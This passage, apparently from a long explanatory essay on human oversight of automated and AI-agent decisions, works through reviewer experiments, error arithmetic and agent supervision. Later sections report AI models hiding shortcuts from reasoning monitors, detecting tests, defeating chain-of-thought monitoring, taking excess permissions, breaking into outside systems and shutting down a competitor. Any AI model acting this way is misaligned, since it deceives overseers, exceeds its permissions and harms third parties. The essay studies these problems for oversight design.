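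Green wanted institutions to take over much of the responsibility. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm. Walter (2023) made a similar argument about the AI Act, saying that governments should use human monitors only in the kinds of cases where such monitors are proven to prevent harm.

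Defenders of human review reply that it can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the evidence against it but point to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors. Under the four conditions they propose, a benefits reviewer would need the power to reverse a refusal, enough knowledge of the claim and the program to see what was wrong, control over her own actions, including her attention, and a desire to prevent harm. A reviewer with ten minutes per case and a target for clearing the queue may have only the power to reverse the refusal.

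Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. This supports Green's complaint about blame, since a reviewer who lacks any of the three may not deserve blame. The disagreement is mainly over what an agency may do before it has evidence. Green would make the agency wait, while a defender of Article 14 could say that a trained reviewer with real authority is worth having in the meantime. That reply is good if the agency would use the program anyway, but bad if the agency would use it only because a reviewer is promised.

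Some designs give the reviewer less to do. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the program gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has two, such as "pay in full" and "reduce", a person chooses between them. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when the program had narrowed their options.

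People can also do some of the oversight before the program runs. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that intervening in individual decisions is fragile. They propose that a person set the system's limits in advance, specify when it must refer a case to someone, and inspect the results afterwards. Their proposal is for AI agents, but a minister could do the same for a benefits program, for instance by ruling that it may never stop a disabled person's income on its own.

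### What happened when researchers tested reviewers

Green and Yiling Chen had run some of the experiments behind his argument. In 2019 they asked 554 people recruited online to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict who would miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Some also saw a computer's risk score. Seeing the score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score also raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones.

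Even with a more accurate prediction, a judge still has to weigh the risk of release against the defendant's freedom. In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 people, seeing risk scores made participants give risk more weight. This increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9% and, in a second task about government loans, reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A reviewer could therefore agree with every prediction and still apply a different policy from the one the legislature chose.

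Neither group consisted of judges or officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands that were closer to the benefits agency's situation. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

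The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, who did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, awareness can improve reviewers' decisions, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although participants' own prejudices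 still had some influence. In interviews, participants described putting their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

Reviewers may not step in when they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 paper on college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

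Human judgement did better in an experiment in a real court. Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The result comes from one county and one tool, and elsewhere the algorithm has done better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a comparison in which an algorithm outperformed judges, who tended to release high-risk defendants if the current charge was minor.

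Whether a human reviewer improves automated decisions seems to depend on whether the person or the program is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. This is a problem for laws on human review, because agencies have most reason to automate the decisions that programs make well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that errors are very hard to detect in a system good enough to be worth using. If a program gets 1% of cases wrong, a reviewer who checks six cases an hour would see a mistake about once every 17 hours.

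*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. Participants in some laboratory studies learned immediately whether they had been right, which a benefits reviewer almost never does. A reviewer may also judge cases differently after she has handled many of them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore covers how to design trials in which people make repeated decisions with an algorithm's help.

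### How many errors twenty reviewers can find

Suppose the benefits program decides a million claims a year and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. The agency employs 20 reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and review six cases an hour. Together they review 192,000 cases. If they pick cases at random, those contain 1,920 errors. If they catch half of these, they find 960, and more than 9,000 people keep a wrong decision. The reviewers spend about 33 hours for each error they find.

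Reviewers also make mistakes. The 192,000 cases include about 190,000 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly change just 1% of those, they create about 1,900 new errors while removing 960, and claimants would be better off without the review. Review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions.

Choosing which cases to review by risk can help a great deal. For example, the program might flag claims with missing documents or unusual earnings. The table compares three ways of picking the same number of cases, again assuming that reviewers catch half the errors they see.

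| Which 192,000 cases the reviewers see | Errors among them | Errors they find | Net change in errors if they also spoil 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 1,920 | 960 | about 940 more |
| Flagged cases containing 60% of all errors | 6,000 | 3,000 | about 1,140 fewer |
| Flagged cases containing 10% of all errors | 1,000 | 500 | about 1,410 more |

The last row shows what can happen if the flags miss the same errors the program does. Robodebt's averaging gave no sign that its false debts were doubtful, so a program that flagged its own doubtful cases might have let those debts through without review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, likewise warns that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. Its experiment used one model on one task and did not observe any reviewers.

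Two programs with nearly the same accuracy can need different numbers of reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On a million claims, people would have to review 96,000 more for the first system than for the second, which is the work of ten reviewers.

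The minister could also start from the accuracy she wants and calculate how many cases people must review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for this. If the program gets a share *a* of cases right, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they see, and the target is *q*, the share of cases they must review is at least

(*q* − *a*) / ((1 − *a*)*c*)

With *a* at 99%, *c* at one half and a target of 99.5%, the answer is 1, so the reviewers would have to see every case. That would take 105 people, even if they never changed a correct decision to a wrong one. For a target of 99.6%, the answer is more than 1, so no number of reviewers would be enough unless they became better at spotting errors or the program made fewer errors.

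Corrections can also make a program look better than it is. In one of Azevedo's examples, a program gets about 67% of its work right and a checker catches 70% of its errors, so about 90% of the final work is right. A minister who sees only the final figure might decide that the program no longer needs a checker. She should keep a separate record of the program's uncorrected decisions.

The minister also needs to know how many errors her reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. It also recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would show whether they can do the job unaided and whether they change their minds too easily. But automation saves little work if reviewers decide every claim themselves, so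 she might ask for this only on some claims.

### Correcting cases or measuring the error rate

The minister can estimate how often the program is wrong by having experts check a random sample of its decisions, though this directly helps only the few claimants whose decisions are corrected. If the experts examine 2,000 of the million decisions and find 20 errors, she can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 0.6% and 1.5%. At an hour per file, this takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one reviewer works in a year.

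The experts must be better at spotting errors than the ordinary reviewers. If they also missed half, they would find only 10 errors in the sample, and the minister would believe that the program makes half as many errors as it does. Having two experts examine every file separately helps guard against this. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first expert caught 6 of the second's 10, so she probably catches about 60% of all errors. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, the sample contains about 20, including about four that neither expert found. The true number is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

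The sample can also show why the program makes errors. Suppose 8 of the errors have one cause, such as counting a backdated payment as new income. That would suggest about 4,000 wrong decisions of this kind among the million. The agency could search its records for that pattern, correct all of those decisions and repair the program. This would help more people than the 3,000 whom twenty reviewers reach with good flags. But this approach works only for errors that share a cause, and the sample may miss rare faults.

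Knowing the error rate also lets the minister make decisions that a reviewer of individual files can't, such as whether to withdraw the program. This is close to what Green wants from institutions. If two experts reviewed each sampled file, the sample would take the time of two and a half of the minister's twenty reviewers, and the rest could work on flagged cases and appeals.

She would still need people to handle appeals, because an accurate national estimate doesn't help a claimant whose payment has stopped. Someone checking the program's routine output usually sees the same data the program used, and may be misled by it in the same way. The reviewer of an appeal has an advantage, because the claimant can supply what the data left out, such as the date her job ended.

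## Whether leaders can oversee organisations of AI agents

A benefits program follows the same steps for every claim, so the minister can test it in advance, but an AI agent chooses its own steps. If the minister gives her backlog to 200 AI agents, supervised by 20 members of staff, she is running something closer to a department than a program. The agents request missing documents, compare records, draft decisions and pass parts of the work to one another.

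### What carries over from human organisations

Much of the usual advice on delegation still applies to AI agents. In the July 2026 essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis argues that whoever delegates to an agent must specify the result, grant no more authority than the task needs, check the work and remain accountable for it. One of his examples is Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson could conceal his losses because he effectively controlled both his own trading and the office that recorded it. An agent that decides claims and writes the only report on those decisions would be in a similar position.

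In some ways agents are easier to oversee than caseworkers. Software can log everything they do, and the minister can copy an agent and run it again. If she suspects that it treats claimants with foreign names differently, her staff can give it the same claim 100 times under one name and 100 times under another. They could not do this with a caseworker, who would notice the repetition.

But copies share faults, and they work faster than people can read. Spinellis warns that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors. If each of the 200 agents settles a claim in six minutes, together they settle 28,000 between six in the evening and eight the next morning, which is the number 56 caseworkers decide in a year. If they all misread a rule that affects one claim in 100, they will make 280 wrong decisions before the first supervisor arrives. Asking another copy to check the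 work may not help, because it may misread the rule the same way.

Agents also have no career at stake, so they lack the hope of promotion that Tullock saw as officials' main reason to flatter their superiors. They also lack a reason to work better when observed, as Telangana's agricultural officers did. Checks on agents therefore help mainly if someone uses the results to correct the claims, the instructions or the model.

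Training can still give agents habits that resemble ambition. Developers reward models for output that scores well, and a model may learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes a test in which several Claude agents, made by the AI company Anthropic, shared a workspace and competed for resources and scores. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competitor. Anthropic designed such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so they cannot show how often it happens in ordinary work.

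Spinellis adds that an agent, unlike a conscientious employee, often won't object to an absurd instruction. But ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 sometimes refused tasks it judged unethical and tried to negotiate limits on permitted ones. The minister might welcome her agents' refusal to send out false debt notices, but they might also refuse to carry out a lawful cut in benefits that parliament had approved.

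### Passing a task down a chain of agents

Agents can delegate too, which recreates the levels of a hierarchy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies ideas about human organisations to these chains of delegation. One is the "zone of indifference", the range of orders a subordinate carries out without scrutiny, which is close to Simon's zone of acceptance. In today's AI models, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model generally complies with anything that does not break a firm rule.

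Suppose the minister asks her agents to clear the backlog of incomplete claims fairly. The first agent tells a second to resolve every claim with missing documents by Friday. The second tells a third to close claims whose documents are more than 30 days late. Each order is permissible and resembles the one before it, but claimants in hospital lose their claims. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may act as "an unthinking router".

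This is Williamson's control loss again. As with caseworkers, sending everyone the minister's original words partly helps, but the third agent must still notice the conflict and stop. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent challenges an order or asks a person when the order is technically safe but ambiguous in context. The right amount of friction is hard to set, because 200 agents that ask about every ambiguity would overwhelm 20 supervisors.

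Tomašev and colleagues also borrow an idea from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from voicing concerns. Similarly, a more capable AI agent may wrongly assume that a weaker one can do a task, and the weaker one may accept it because training has made it inclined to agree and follow instructions. They would apply the strictest controls to actions that nobody can undo. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether agents organised this way make fewer mistakes.

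The minister has less control when a chain of agents extends beyond her agency. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the minister's agent asks an employer's agent for payslips and receives wrong figures, her logs will show only what her agent received. To find out why the figures were wrong, she would need to have already negotiated a right to inspect the employer's records.

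### How many agents one person can supervise

Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They do not give a number, because they expect it to vary with the task, the consequences of mistakes and the reliability of everyone involved.

If agents queue for a supervisor's checks, the number that one person can keep busy depends on how long each agent works alone and how long each check takes. Suppose an agent works alone for *T* minutes on a batch of claims, then waits while a person checks the batch for *H* minutes. Each agent needs *H* minutes of attention in every *T* + *H* minutes, so one person can keep at most 1 + *T*/*H* agents busy.

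| Agent works alone for | Person checks each batch for | Agents one person can keep busy | Batches checked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 31 | 60 |

Making the agents three times as fast reduces the supervisor's span from seven agents to three, and she still checks only 12 batches an hour. If each supervisor oversaw seven agents, the minister would need 29 supervisors for her 200 agents, and more if several agents often finished at once. A wide span is not evidence of good oversight, because the last row could describe a supervisor with excellent automatic tests or one who approves almost everything unread.

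In the mathematical model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026), firms that replace people with AI develop flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control. The results assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of people rises with skill. The paper also cites a rival model, by Xu and colleagues, in which spans don't necessarily move steadily in one direction as AI improves. The minister would still have to measure how long a person needs to check a batch of claims properly, because neither result provides that figure.

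### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. After each instruction, the agent took about ten actions and wrote about 2,400 words on average.

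A person reading 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to read that much. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn, meaning the work between one instruction and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The comparison is inexact because it uses an average and a median from different samples, but someone who read everything would struggle to keep up with even one agent.

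People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without their approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

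This may be a sensible change, like a manager who stops signing every letter but still reads some of them. We can't tell from the figures, because a person can interrupt often and still miss the serious mistakes. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at that time, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to their preference.

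Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps a supervisor with too many agents to watch, but only if the agents recognise when they are unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Newer data on approvals are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe. But given how often they reject plans, people seem to examine the plan and then approve the steps with little scrutiny, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

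Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But this does not easily explain the decline within a session, because they had just as little to lose at the start.

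Steering by plans resembles Simon's idea of settling the premises of a decision and leaving the rest to subordinates. But an acceptable plan can contain a disastrous step. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught this, but a supervisor who had read only the request would have seen nothing wrong with it.

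People at Google still take part in most of the work. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers now supervised teams of agents (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). But in October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that humans remain involved, although parts of AI research are becoming automated.

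The two figures are compatible because a person can direct a change without writing any of it. "Steer" could mean anything from an hour's review to a one-line instruction, so the 88% does not measure how well anyone understood the changes. At the same rate, a laboratory that made 10,000 changes a week would make 1,200 that nobody had steered.

Software is also unusually easy to oversee. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can test code and that errors in code surface quickly, whereas judging legal work takes a qualified person. The minister's supervisors would have no automatic test for whether a claimant with depression can hold down a job.

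### AI systems as supervisors

If people approve too much without looking, another AI system could do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic has since made this checker the default for many users.

The human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed. If they had been as good at spotting these as the ones the checker caught, they would have caught about 16. Adding a tired human to the automatic checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%, though an expert looking at a few cases might do better.

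Anthropic was testing a product it sells, and it does not say how many safe commands the checker blocked in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in and Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions.

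An AI manager did worse in Project Vend, in which Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent had lost money by giving discounts to staff who asked for them. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which an AI chief executive set the agent targets and ruled on its requests, though the two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled.

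Anthropic thought the shop might have begun to make money despite its chief executive. A written procedure helped more, because it made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The case illustrates the danger of putting similar agents at both levels of a hierarchy. The chief executive shared the shopkeeper's weakness for pleasing customers, so it replaced one kind of generosity with another. This was a small test in a single shop, however, and models have improved a great deal since.

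Newer models have a related bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the minister had an AI system choose between an agent's assessment of a claimant and an experienced caseworker's, it might keep choosing the agent's even when the caseworker's was better. Her figures would then show the agents outperforming her staff.

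These results fit the view that oversight depends on what the overseer can recognise. A command that would delete a database is dangerous by a standard anyone can state beforehand. Deciding which of two pieces of research is better takes judgement, and the models favoured their own work when they made that decision. The minister could use an automatic checker to stop agents from paying the wrong account, but she would need people to judge difficult assessments without being told whether an agent or a caseworker wrote them.

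### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives supervisors a record that a caseworker's file doesn't contain. If an AI agent handling a benefits claim writes that it will mark a document as checked without opening it, a monitor that reads this reasoning could stop the agent before it does so.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally damaged this source of information during one training run, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

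This could mislead a leader. Suppose the minister's agents take 100 shortcuts a week and mention 90 of them, and after similar training they take 80 and mention 40. Her weekly report would show shortcuts falling by more than half, when they had really fallen by a fifth and the number left out of the report had risen from 10 to 40.

Staff who fear blame learn what not to report in much the same way, as some of Edmondson's nurses seem to have done. In both cases, the penalty fell partly on the report. But a nurse knows that she is keeping quiet, whereas training can make a model less likely to write some kinds of sentence even when there is no intention to deceive. A nurse may also tell an inquiry years later what she left out, while investigators of a model have to compare what it wrote with what it did.

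Google cited the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. American aviation follows a similar principle by having NASA, not the regulator, collect pilots' reports. The minister could use evidence from the claims themselves to correct her agents' shortcuts, without penalising what they write in their reasoning, so that it stays informative.

Even undamaged reasoning has limits as evidence. By default, Google's Gemini 4 Argon writes reasoning that people can read. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. If so, the reasoning should be most informative about difficult work, where the model needs to write more of it down. A supervisor should rely on it less for easy tasks, including those that could do great harm.

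### What laboratory leaders know about their own agents

The companies that build the most advanced agents also use them, and can inspect them more closely than any customer can. If any leaders can know what their agents are doing, the leaders of these companies should be able to.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report on the forum LessWrong. The report's subjects include misalignment, which means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

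METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

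On this account, Anthropic's leaders had probably reached the right conclusion without good enough evidence for it. That matters because the models keep improving. A minister might safely employ an untested official who can only file letters, but she would not know from this whether she could trust him with payments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had made a similar complaint about a different part of the previous report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

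METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was accurate.

An AI laboratory's tests may also mislead its leaders. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic found models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thought the models might also understand more about how it monitors them than its researchers believe. Gouldner's gypsum workers also behaved differently under inspection, but their managers knew that they smoked on other days. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, and acknowledges that its measures of whether models notice them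 are imperfect.

Real incidents can reveal what tests miss. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment's configuration gave them access.

The last case Anthropic disclosed happened in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. It tried and failed to leave the exercise eight times, then broke into an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's private information. A human supervisor who saw a subordinate ask eight times to stop would probably have investigated. Anthropic had logged everything,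 which made it possible to discover the incident, but not early enough to prevent the harm. The company did not disclose the incident until September, when SC Media described it as newly discovered.

Once investigators looked, they could learn things about the model that are hard to establish about people. Only 1% of the passages in its reasoning raised the possibility that the target belonged to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned the model repeatedly afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. No inquiry could put the same question to Paula Vennells many times and count her answers. But even consistent answers may not correctly explain why the model acted as it did.

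Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour in the four cases misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The company had earlier written to Congress attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached outside systems, but not why they discounted signs that those systems were real. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four cases independently.

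The minister would know less than Anthropic does. She would probably rent her agents from such a company, and Spinellis warns that suppliers can change a model's behaviour without telling their customers. If that happened overnight, all 200 agents could begin deciding claims differently. Every morning, she could have them decide the same 500 old claims, for which experts had already settled the right answers, and suspend new decisions if the results changed. She would then learn of a common fault before the agents had applied it to another 28,000 people, but she would not learn what the supplier had altered, and the test would miss changes that affected only unusual claims.
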